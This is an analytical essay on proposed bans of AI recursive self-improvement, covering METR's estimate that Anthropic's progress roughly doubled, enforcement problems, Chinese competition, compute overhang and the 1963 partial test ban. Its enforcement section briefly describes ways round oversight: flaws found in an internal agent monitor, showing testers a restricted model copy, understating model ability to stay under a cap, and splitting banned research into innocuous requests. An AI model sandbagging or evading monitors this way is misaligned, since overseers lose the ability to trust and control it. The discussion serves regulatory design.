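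In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations are a useful target because a law can more easily regulate how a company sets up its research than what a model can do. Such a law could require a person to approve each large experiment, limit the computing power that agents may use without permission, and forbid agents to put their results straight into the next training run. It would then allow a coding assistant but ban an unsupervised research system, even if both used the same model.

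The weakness of that approach is that people can approve every experiment while AI makes the whole process much faster. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in May and criticised the company for considering full automation but neglecting the acceleration that could come before it.

A law can clearly restrict the use of AI to improve AI without relying on the concept of recursive self-improvement. Ban RSI's freeze, for example, forbids certain companies from using certain models for certain work. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and artist who writes about AI, doubts that the concept is coherent, and the range of definitions gives his doubt some support. Engineers have also used computers to design better computers for decades, and hardly anyone describes those computers as improving themselves.

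### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

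This finding applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated as much.

METR based its main public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or it may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

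METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of it, perhaps 80 per cent. Other factors had probably helped in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

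Still, there is some reason to trust the finding, because METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points out that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear when the data include models that Anthropic has kept for internal use.

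### How much a ban would slow progress

METR's two main figures allow a rough estimate of what a ban could achieve. Suppose progress runs at R times its early-2025 rate, and a is the share of the acceleration due to AI. A perfectly enforced ban that removed all of AI's help would reduce the rate to 1 + (1 − a)(R − 1). With R at 2 and a at 80 per cent, the rate would fall from 2 to 1.2, a 40 per cent slowdown that would still leave progress 20 per cent faster than in early 2025.

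METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3, and its 80 per cent figure for AI's share is a guess. The table shows the result under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Rate now | AI's share of the acceleration | Rate after the ban | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's central figures | 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 40% |
| Low speed-up | 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 18% |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 80% | 1.08 | 23% |
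| High speed-up | 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 53% |
| AI's share barely a majority | 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 25% |

The formula assumes that removing AI would leave everything else unchanged. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives reasons to doubt this. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate on their own.

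Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and chips matter equally, the rate of progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about AI's role and estimates that it would take four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the new rate. Her final estimate, which she considers very uncertain, is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

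Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about twelvefold, but this adds little support. In its May review, METR judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at estimating such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

If Cotra is roughly right, a complete ban would slow progress more than the formula suggests. Anthropic would lose about nine-tenths of its effective research labour, and the remaining problems would be harder than those its researchers faced in 2025. Progress could fall below 1.2 and possibly below the old rate. But the company would keep every method it had already found with AI's help and could hire more people.

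Ban RSI's version is much milder because companies could keep using today's models for research, so the fall from 2 to 1.2 does not apply to it. At first the freeze would have almost no effect, since it only prevents the rate from rising further. Its value depends on how much the rate would have risen without it.

Supporters of the ban expect AI's speed-up of AI research to grow quickly. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, suggests that this year's doubling could become a fourfold speed-up and then an eightfold one. If those were the rates over the next two years, developers would make as much progress as they used to make in twelve. A freeze at the twofold rate would limit them to four years' worth, cutting progress by half in the first year and by three-quarters in the second. If the rate would have stayed at twofold anyway, the ban would not slow progress.

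METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson takes this finding as slight evidence against a limit, but still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will limit progress to several times today's rate. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, in which case research would have to wait for more chips. Campaigners can accept these limits, because progress at several times today's rate would still be very dangerous if they are right about the risk.

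Cotra's argument also suggests that the ban would slow AI progress more than Ban RSI says. The campaign promises that progress would continue at its current pace, but if ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed amount of help from AI will not sustain that pace. Companies could partly make up for this by running more copies of today's models as they installed more chips, so the pace would probably decline slowly.

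Even so, the current rate may be too fast for safety. Linch thinks superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 if this year's doubling is a one-off jump, and by 2027 if the acceleration continues. If these dates are right, the freeze would gain a year or two. They are only a rough guide, because Linch is an advocate and overstates METR's finding by attributing almost all of the acceleration to AI. But they help explain why the campaign describes its ban as a first step and would prefer a full pause.

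### Detecting violations inside companies

A developer that used a forbidden model for research would not need to build or sell anything that satellites or customers could detect, so inspectors would need access to the company itself. Large models run on central servers, which can log every request, and agents that run experiments use a lot of chips. A regulator could require companies to keep these logs and compare them with the computing power each research team used.

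Logs help only if the monitoring works. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI has since said it fixed those that affected systems in use. The records needed to prove a violation could also be incomplete because the company had no strong reason to keep them properly. Khanna's bill would make it a crime for employees to disable logging and would put independent auditors inside every frontier developer.

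Regulators could not rely on a company's own account of how much AI speeds it up. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version that the factor might be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

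This case shows that rounding can determine whether a rule applies when its threshold is exactly twice the old rate, but not that Anthropic was hiding anything. Even with eleven weeks inside the company and unusually good access, METR could only guess how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. An inspector enforcing a ban would need that information, and a legal right to it, to police an exemption for safety research.

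Ban RSI's rule avoids the need to measure acceleration. Testers would ask a new model to help with AI research and see whether its safeguards made it refuse. The campaign compares these safeguards with those that block hacking, but safeguards against hacking mostly restrain customers. Here, the company that controls the safeguards is also the most likely to want to remove them. It could train an unrestricted copy and show the testers a restricted one. Whistleblowers and chip records would be the main protection against this.

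AI research also looks a lot like ordinary programming. A model that can clean a bank's data or speed up a weather simulation can do much the same for a training run. A researcher could divide a banned project into small requests that each looked harmless, so the safeguards would either block a lot of legitimate work or miss some of the research.

A drafter would also have to decide whether a new model may help produce training data for other models. Developers already use models to write practice problems for other models and to mark their answers. Allowing this would let the new model help build its successor, while forbidding it would make the ban affect routine training as well as research. Ban RSI's published demands don't settle the question, which could matter more in practice than the wording about research.

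Companies might also understate a new model's ability so that it stays under the cap. The campaign recognises this danger and makes its suggested measure conditional on companies not understating ability. Testers could check for understatement by training the model a little further and seeing whether its scores rise suspiciously fast.

### Restricting only the leader

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, has proposed a narrower ban that would stop only the leading lab from using its top model for research. This would be easier to enforce, since inspectors could focus on one company and one model. It would also reduce the reward for being first, because competitors could keep using their best models and catch up. If one of them took the lead, the restriction would apply to it instead.

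Howard's rule seems best suited to preventing one company from pulling far ahead through self-improvement. It would do less to slow the field as a whole, because the leader could still use its second-best model, which might be only a few months older. If the top model allowed progress at twice the old rate and the previous one allowed 1.8 times, the rule would slow the leader by 10 per cent. The limit would also rise with every new model, because the former top model would become legal for research once the company trained a better one.

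Officials would also have to decide which company was leading. When two companies are nearly level, the answer can depend on the choice of tests, and both would have an incentive to come second. A company might delay testing its best model or keep the model secret, and regulators would then know less about the most capable systems than they do now.

Ban RSI's cap would avoid the ranking problem because it would apply to all large companies and stay fixed. But because it would stay fixed, companies would fight it harder as their newer models improved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested something between this cap and Howard's rule, a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Howard's rule and Amodei's would both eventually let each generation of AI help with research, so they would slow the feedback loop but not stop it.

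## Bans that bind one country or last a short time

Howard's rule would hold back one company while its competitors caught up. A ban in one country could likewise let foreign competitors catch up, which is probably the most familiar objection to any American ban. Another worry, if a ban lasts only a year or two, is that developers will rush to make up the lost progress when it ends.

### The argument from foreign rivals

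In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026), a former national security official, said that the Trump administration's AI policy "rightly recognizes that America must win the AI race with China". Spelled out, the argument that a national ban would lose that race has four premises:

1. The ban would stop developers in the leading country and leave its rivals free to continue.
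2. Rivals would keep advancing at close to their present pace without the leader.
3. They would overtake the leader before the ban ended or they agreed to stop too.
4. The world would be in more danger with them ahead.

An American ban would certainly bind the leading country. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023, as measured by its capabilities index, came from the United States. A ban in Britain, or in a single American state, would stop much less and mostly move the work elsewhere. The usual worry about an American ban is Chinese models, which have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

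The size of the gap depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. The longer gap is probably more accurate, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Many leading Chinese models are open, so these figures are a reasonable guide to how far behind those models are. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at only four months.

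Some evidence also suggests that Chinese companies are closer than the averages indicate. In July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open model. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot chose the tests, but the gap is still clearly a matter of months.

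### What Chinese developers get from abroad

Chinese developers rely on American companies for chips and for models to learn from, so a ban that stopped only American development might slow them too. If they kept advancing just as fast, an American lead of seven months would disappear in seven months.

*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Domestic chips now make up more than half of the Chinese market, but the largest training runs still mostly use Nvidia's, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

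Part of the difficulty is software. Developers have built their tools around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would have to rebuild much of their work to switch. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) reports one researcher's estimate that moving to Huawei's chips could add at least 50 per cent to a project's time and cost. Even so, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, describes five models trained on Chinese chips and says that more developers are trying such chips for the earlier phases of training.

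Other Chinese developers seem to have obtained restricted American chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published files of Chinese models, recovered traces of the numbers each model started from, and searched for hardware that would produce the same numbers. Six models released by four companies since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This shows that the companies created the starting numbers on Blackwell chips and suggests, without proving, that they also trained the models on them. If they did, Chinese developers still depend on American chips, but export controls have not kept those chips from them.

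Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for renting large amounts of computing power this way. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has missed its planned November release of a new flagship model, and the rule could delay the release into 2027.

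One of the sources blamed part of Z.AI's delay on American safeguards against distillation. Chinese companies' reliance on answers from American models matters most for the argument about rivals because a ban would affect it directly. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. If American companies stopped making stronger models, Chinese developers could keep learning from the existing ones but would have no new ones to copy. They would also have to find out for themselves which expensive ideas work.

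Chinese companies could still make progress with limited computing power. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April that the shortage had pushed them towards better algorithms and engineering. Z.AI says that a new design lets its latest model, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* may therefore understate their prospects.

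### How long a lead would last

If the leader stops completely, a rival that starts L months behind and moves at a fraction v of its old pace catches up after L/v months. The table uses the gaps already mentioned. The middle column shows the result if every project takes 50 per cent longer, as the researcher estimated for a switch to Huawei chips. The last column shows the result if the pace halves, as Moonshot's release schedule might suggest.

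| Gap when the ban starts | Pace unchanged | Projects take 50% longer | Half the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 10.5 months | 14 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 21 months | 28 months |

These figures are rough. A model that arrives late may also be a bigger step, and a rival could take longer to make its first original advance than it took to copy the previous one. Still, the figures suggest that a one-year American ban would not necessarily give China the lead, while a ban of several years very likely would if nothing else changed.

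Most of the slowdown in the table comes from export controls, which the United States could have with or without a ban. A ban on large training runs might weaken those controls. American developers would need fewer chips, and the companies that sell or rent chips would want other customers. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres which expect to lose Chinese customers are already approaching American ones. If an American ban left those data centres short of customers, they would have a strong reason to go back to the Chinese companies, so Congress would have to keep the controls and probably tighten them. A long ban would also give China more time to build a chip industry that the controls could not restrict.

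### Whether a different leader would be worse

By the earlier formula for displacement, a ban does harm only if rivals' work is more dangerous than the work it replaces, which depends on the danger one fears. If the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligent system, it matters little who builds it, and a ban that delays it by a year is an improvement even if the builder is Chinese. The builder matters a great deal if the danger is a government using AI to dominate others. Anthropic takes this second view in a 2026 paper on competition with China, arguing that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI. Another concern is that Chinese developers tend to publish their models, which nobody can then recall, though their government might stop them if it feared losing control of AI.

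The less careful developer could also be domestic. If one cautious company stopped voluntarily, its American competitors would take its place within months. A national law would prevent this by binding them all, an advantage that critics of unilateral bans often overlook.

### Companies that would slow down only together

Anthropic said in June 2026 that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It expected to slow down or pause temporarily if the other developers at or near the frontier did so too and there were a reliable way to check that they had.

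The pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop on the same terms and to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that compliance can be checked, but added that such regimes took decades to build. It said that one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider discussion.

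Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, as saying "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before the warning. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agreed with the warning but thought Anthropic had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them.

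A reader in Beijing would have a further reason for doubt, because the company that offers a joint pause also urges the US government not to let China catch up. These positions are compatible, since a country with a lead can bargain from strength, but a pause that kept every country at its current level would also preserve the American lead.

Whether an offer like this can work depends on how much a developer would gain by racing alone. Suppose two developers each value a joint stop at 3, a race between them at 1, and stopping while the other races at 0. If racing alone is worth 2, a developer should stop whenever it thinks the other is more likely than not to stop too, and inspections can provide that reassurance. If racing alone is worth 4, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Inspections then help only if they catch a cheat quickly enough for the other developer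 to resume before losing much.

Anthropic seems to think the situation is closer to the second case. It called the incentive to cheat "enormous", because whoever continued during a pause could take the lead, and it thinks training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Its insistence on checking others is therefore understandable. But the offer only states what the company expects to do, and it requires nothing of Anthropic until someone else builds the system of checks.

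A national ban could meet much of the condition. Every frontier model so far is American, so a federal law could stop all the leading developers at once, and federal inspectors could check that they complied. People would still disagree about whether Chinese companies, which are seven months behind, count as "near the frontier".

### Moving first

Supporters of a national ban can reply that some country has to stop first, because if each waits until all the others have verifiably stopped, none will stop. A government that had already stopped its own companies could show foreign inspectors what compliance looks like, and would have staff who knew how to check for it. An American ban would also remove one of China's best reasons for racing, its fear of what America will do with its lead.

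The obvious objection to pausing first is that a country gives up something it could have traded. China would benefit from an American pause whether or not it joined, and might prefer to use the time to catch up. Congress could reduce this problem with a ban that lasted a year and continued only if China agreed to inspections. If the American lead was seven months and export controls had halved the Chinese pace, the United States could stop for the full year and resume about a month ahead. A second year-long pause would then put it behind. If the lead was only four months, the United States would lose it eight months into the first pause.

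*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, argues that countries would want to join a treaty once their leaders understood that superintelligence would kill them too. In the example of the two developers, racing alone would then have a negative value. According to the site, people who expect cheating imagine leaders who believe AI has a 95 per cent chance of making them rich and powerful and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A coalition that included the major powers could pressure any leader who still thought this way, using military force if necessary.

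This reasoning supports a treaty better than it supports moving alone. President Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests that at least one essential leader doesn't yet see it this way. The site's recent precedent for enforcement, the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, is also of limited use because Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But an American government that had accepted the danger and made some sacrifice to act on it would be a more believable negotiating partner than one that had only made speeches.

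### The jump when a ban ends

Foreign progress would also put pressure on Congress to lift a ban. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists a "Sputnik moment", a sudden fear of being overtaken, among the things that could cause a government to drop a limit on training. In 2023 Nora Belrose expected progress in other countries to set a deadline for any pause that was not international. She thought this would make the pause much harder to end gradually.

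Belrose worried that ending a pause suddenly would be dangerous because of compute overhang. She observed that most proposals for a pause restricted training but not chip design, since chips have so many other uses. Computing power per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years, and developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended. She thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from abrupt advances of this kind, because when each system is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can see what goes wrong and fix it before the next one.

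Her sixteenfold jump takes a decade because she counts only improvements in chips. Developers have also been buying many more chips, so the same jump could happen much sooner. If usable computing power grows fourfold a year during a two-year ban on large training runs, developers could start runs 4 × 4 = 16 times larger on the day the ban ends than when it began. If they buy fewer chips during the ban and usable computing power grows only 1.5-fold a year, the jump is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold. Growth of g-fold a year during a ban of T years produces a jump of g to the power T.

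After the sixteenfold jump, developers would be training models as large as if there had been no ban, so the ban would have held back larger models only during its two years. The 2.25-fold jump equals only about seven months of growth at the old rate. Developers would restart 17 months behind where they would have been, and that delay would last unless growth was then faster than before. Better training methods would add little to either jump, because developers could already have used most of them in smaller runs.

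What companies could accumulate during a temporary ban depends on what it prohibits. A compute threshold leaves inference legal, so companies would keep buying chips to serve customers and could use them for training once the threshold was lifted. Under a ban on data centres, they would accumulate fewer usable chips, as described earlier. A ban on using new models for AI research would leave companies with better models to use for research as soon as it ended. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against temporary bans that let the rest of the industry keep growing.

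### Replies to the overhang argument

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that a pause gains time before it can cause a jump in AI capabilities. This matters most if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause. The August 2023 essay also predicts that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI progress needs. Investors would spend less on chip factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to be done in sequence, so more money after the pause could not instantly make up for the delay.

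A pause would lose researchers time overall only if it left them less time with powerful but not yet dangerous models than they would otherwise have had. The essay supposes that this period would normally last a couple of years, so an overhang would be clearly harmful only if developers used it up within months, or a year at most. The author doubts that they could move so quickly.

AI Impacts adds that a pause would deprive companies of practice as well as revenue from better models. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. It expects developers to make up some, but not all, of the lost progress after a pause. It also accepts Belrose's main point that time is most valuable when models are close to being dangerous, because researchers then know more about what they are dealing with.

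These replies are less convincing for a partial ban than for a general pause. Inference would still be legal and profitable, so demand for chips might hardly fall, and companies would keep their engineers and much of their income. They would lack experience with very large training runs, which would slow them somewhat, but perhaps not for long.

A ban that never lapses creates no jump, provided that nobody can evade it. The permanent ban on superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill would therefore avoid the problem, at least until a later Congress repealed it. This does little for supporters of a moratorium, who have promised that the ban will end, but they could raise the limit in steps. In the sixteenfold example, if the legal size of a run rose sixteenfold each year after the ban while computing power continued to grow fourfold each year, developers would use up the overhang over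 two years of fast growth instead of in one jump. Belrose's doubts about whether politicians would keep to such a schedule still apply.

### The search for earlier overhangs

If overhangs were common, they should show up in the history of other technologies. A researcher at AI Impacts searched for them in 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies, examining several hundred graphs. He looked for cases in which an outside factor had stopped a technology's progress while an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly.

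He found only one reasonable match, the land speed record. Nobody made significant progress on it between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the Second World War. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and when drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years. It did not quite return to its old trend, and progress soon stopped again. Progress in optical cables looked similar on a graph, but technical problems with the cables caused that pause.

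Readers suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as a possible example of overhang, because the United States built warships extraordinarily fast after them. The researcher checked and found what looked like an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. The figures were unreliable, however, and the United States was at war, so it would have built many ships even if no treaty had held it back.

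He concluded that overhang is possible but should not be the default expectation. That seems fair, though the search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. Outside forces had rarely halted work on any of these technologies and then let it resume, so there were few chances for an overhang to appear. The one example of overhang he found is also a problem for supporters of compute thresholds. Jet engines kept improving because air forces and airlines wanted them, and racing drivers were a negligible part of the market. Under a ban on large training runs, demand for inference would likewise keep the chip industry growing.

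### Belrose's other predictions

Belrose also argued that a pause would damage alignment research by forcing researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought the field had achieved little before 2020, when it had no capable models to study. No government has imposed such a pause, but later work supports her view that better models help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem, how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and scored the agents on how much of it they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

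People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size commercial models. Still, researchers limited to GPT-4 could not have run that experiment. The same evidence weakens her objection to a ban today, because researchers could keep their current models, which are far stronger than the ones she worried they would be stuck with. Ban RSI's exemption for safety research would let them use newer models too.

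Her belief that AI would advance gradually unless a pause disrupted it has proved less accurate. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed within a year, even though there was no pause. This speedup is far smaller than the sudden takeoff she feared, but it means that doing nothing no longer guarantees the steady progress she wanted to protect.

Belrose predicted that developers in countries with a pause would train remotely on hardware in countries without one. Chinese companies have done something similar by renting chips abroad, though to avoid export controls rather than a pause. This supports her claim that work would move. She also predicted that developers who moved their work would take less care over safety, which would make displacement harmful rather than merely unhelpful, but the rentals don't show that. The United States had restricted chip exports for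 years before its November rule covered rented chips, so a national ban should cover remote training from the start.

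## What earlier partial bans did

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests stayed legal, and the three countries carried out about 1,200 of them over the next three decades. This fits Belrose's prediction that banned work would move elsewhere. People who think a partial ban takes the pressure off governments to agree on a full one also use the treaty as their main historical example.

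### Why the 1963 ban was partial

The three governments had first tried to stop all testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and fear of fallout grew into a worldwide campaign. The governments suspended their tests in 1958 and began to negotiate, but they could not agree on how to detect cheating. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a conference of scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake, so the Americans also wanted to send inspectors. They first asked for about 20 inspections a year, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,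 offered two or three and then withdrew the offer.

According to the IAEA, Britain and the United States proposed a ban on only atmospheric and underwater nuclear tests in April 1959, as a first step. The Soviet Union held out for a full ban until July 1963, when Khrushchev accepted a partial one because it needed no inspectors. Kimball and Boese report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003) that the negotiators then finished the treaty in ten days.

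By then the 1958 suspension had collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. This may be a better example than the land speed record of the jump that critics fear when a pause ends. The nuclear powers more than made up for the tests they skipped, averaging 57 a year from 1955 to 1958 and 63 a year from 1959 to 1962, even though the second period included nearly three years of suspension. But the Berlin crisis probably contributed as much to the surge as any backlog did.

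### More tests, much less fallout

The table groups the yearly figures Fedchenko compiled for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*. The first column of figures includes a few underwater tests.

| Period | The three signatories, atmospheric | The three signatories, underground | Other countries, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1962 | 453 | 93 | 6 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 3 |
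| 1964–2017 | 0 | 1,199 | 257 |

The signatories obeyed the treaty by moving their tests underground, and they kept testing at much the same pace. From 1964 to 1990 the world averaged 52 tests a year, close to the rate of the late 1950s. The United States had already begun the move, carrying out 57 of its 96 tests in 1962 underground. The Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests before the treaty, so it had to change much more.

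The earlier formula for displacement, B(1 − dr), gives opposite results for this treaty depending on the danger considered. Nearly all the banned testing moved underground, so d was close to 1. For fallout, r was close to 0 because a fully contained underground test emits a negligible amount, as the United Nations explains, so the ban kept almost all its value. For the development of more advanced weapons, r was close to 1, so the ban achieved very little.

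Fallout fell sharply. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from weapons tests peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about 5 per cent of the natural background, and later fell to about 0.005. A 2001 study by American health agencies, which Burr and Montford cite, tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Ending atmospheric tests probably saved many lives, whether or not it helped disarmament.

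Underground tests sometimes leaked. In December 1970, an American test called Baneberry opened a fissure in the Nevada desert and released a radioactive cloud that exposed 86 workers and drifted into Canada. The treaty forbade any explosion that spread debris beyond the testing country's borders, so these leaks could violate it. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reproduces a State Department document describing a "gentleman's agreement" between the superpowers not to publicise the leaks. Each government had little reason to expose the other because both wanted to protect the treaty and their own test programmes.

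France and China never signed the treaty, and together they carried out another 69 atmospheric tests. France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980, partly because of international pressure. Higuchi notes in *Political Fallout* that no newly declared nuclear country has ever tested in the atmosphere. A partial ban can evidently create a norm that also restrains countries outside it, though in this case the last of them took 17 years to stop.

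### Whether the treaty took the pressure off

By January 1964, Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was worried that the treaty, the end of the Cuban crisis and signs of friendlier relations had encouraged the public to turn its attention elsewhere. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) shows that public attention did shift. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 per cent did.

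Boyer gives several reasons why Americans became less afraid of nuclear war, one of which is that treaties gave the appearance of progress. Americans could also no longer see the tests, officials were promoting civilian nuclear power, and strategists offered reassuring theories of deterrence that few outsiders could follow. Relations with the Soviet Union had improved too, so some of the loss of fear was reasonable. Then the peace movement turned its attention to the Vietnam War. In 1969, 63 per cent of Americans listed Vietnam among the country's most important problems and 2 per cent listed nuclear war.

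But Vietnam came too late to explain most of the early decline. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had once attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in the spring of 1964 after only 25 turned up. The major American escalation in Vietnam didn't begin until February 1965. One student group in Wisconsin had already switched its attention to Vietnam in the autumn of 1963, but the timing still suggests that the treaty and the thaw around it caused much of the early decline. The two causes are hard to separate, since the treaty was part of the thaw.

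The journalist I. F. Stone argued in The New York Review of Books in 1970 that parents had joined the campaign because radioactive strontium was turning up in their children's milk. Once the atmospheric tests stopped, he wrote, campaigners could point only to the more abstract danger of nuclear war, and support "evaporated rapidly". Campaigns against data centres have a similar weakness, because many of their supporters care more about electricity bills than about catastrophe. If a law solved the local problems, the wider campaign could lose much of its support.

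Stone's other complaint was about what Kennedy promised in return for military support. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to the treaty on four conditions: a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring. General Curtis LeMay told senators that the treaty would probably increase the military budget. Senator George McGovern, who supported the treaty, complained that an observer might think the Senate was approving it to accelerate the arms race.

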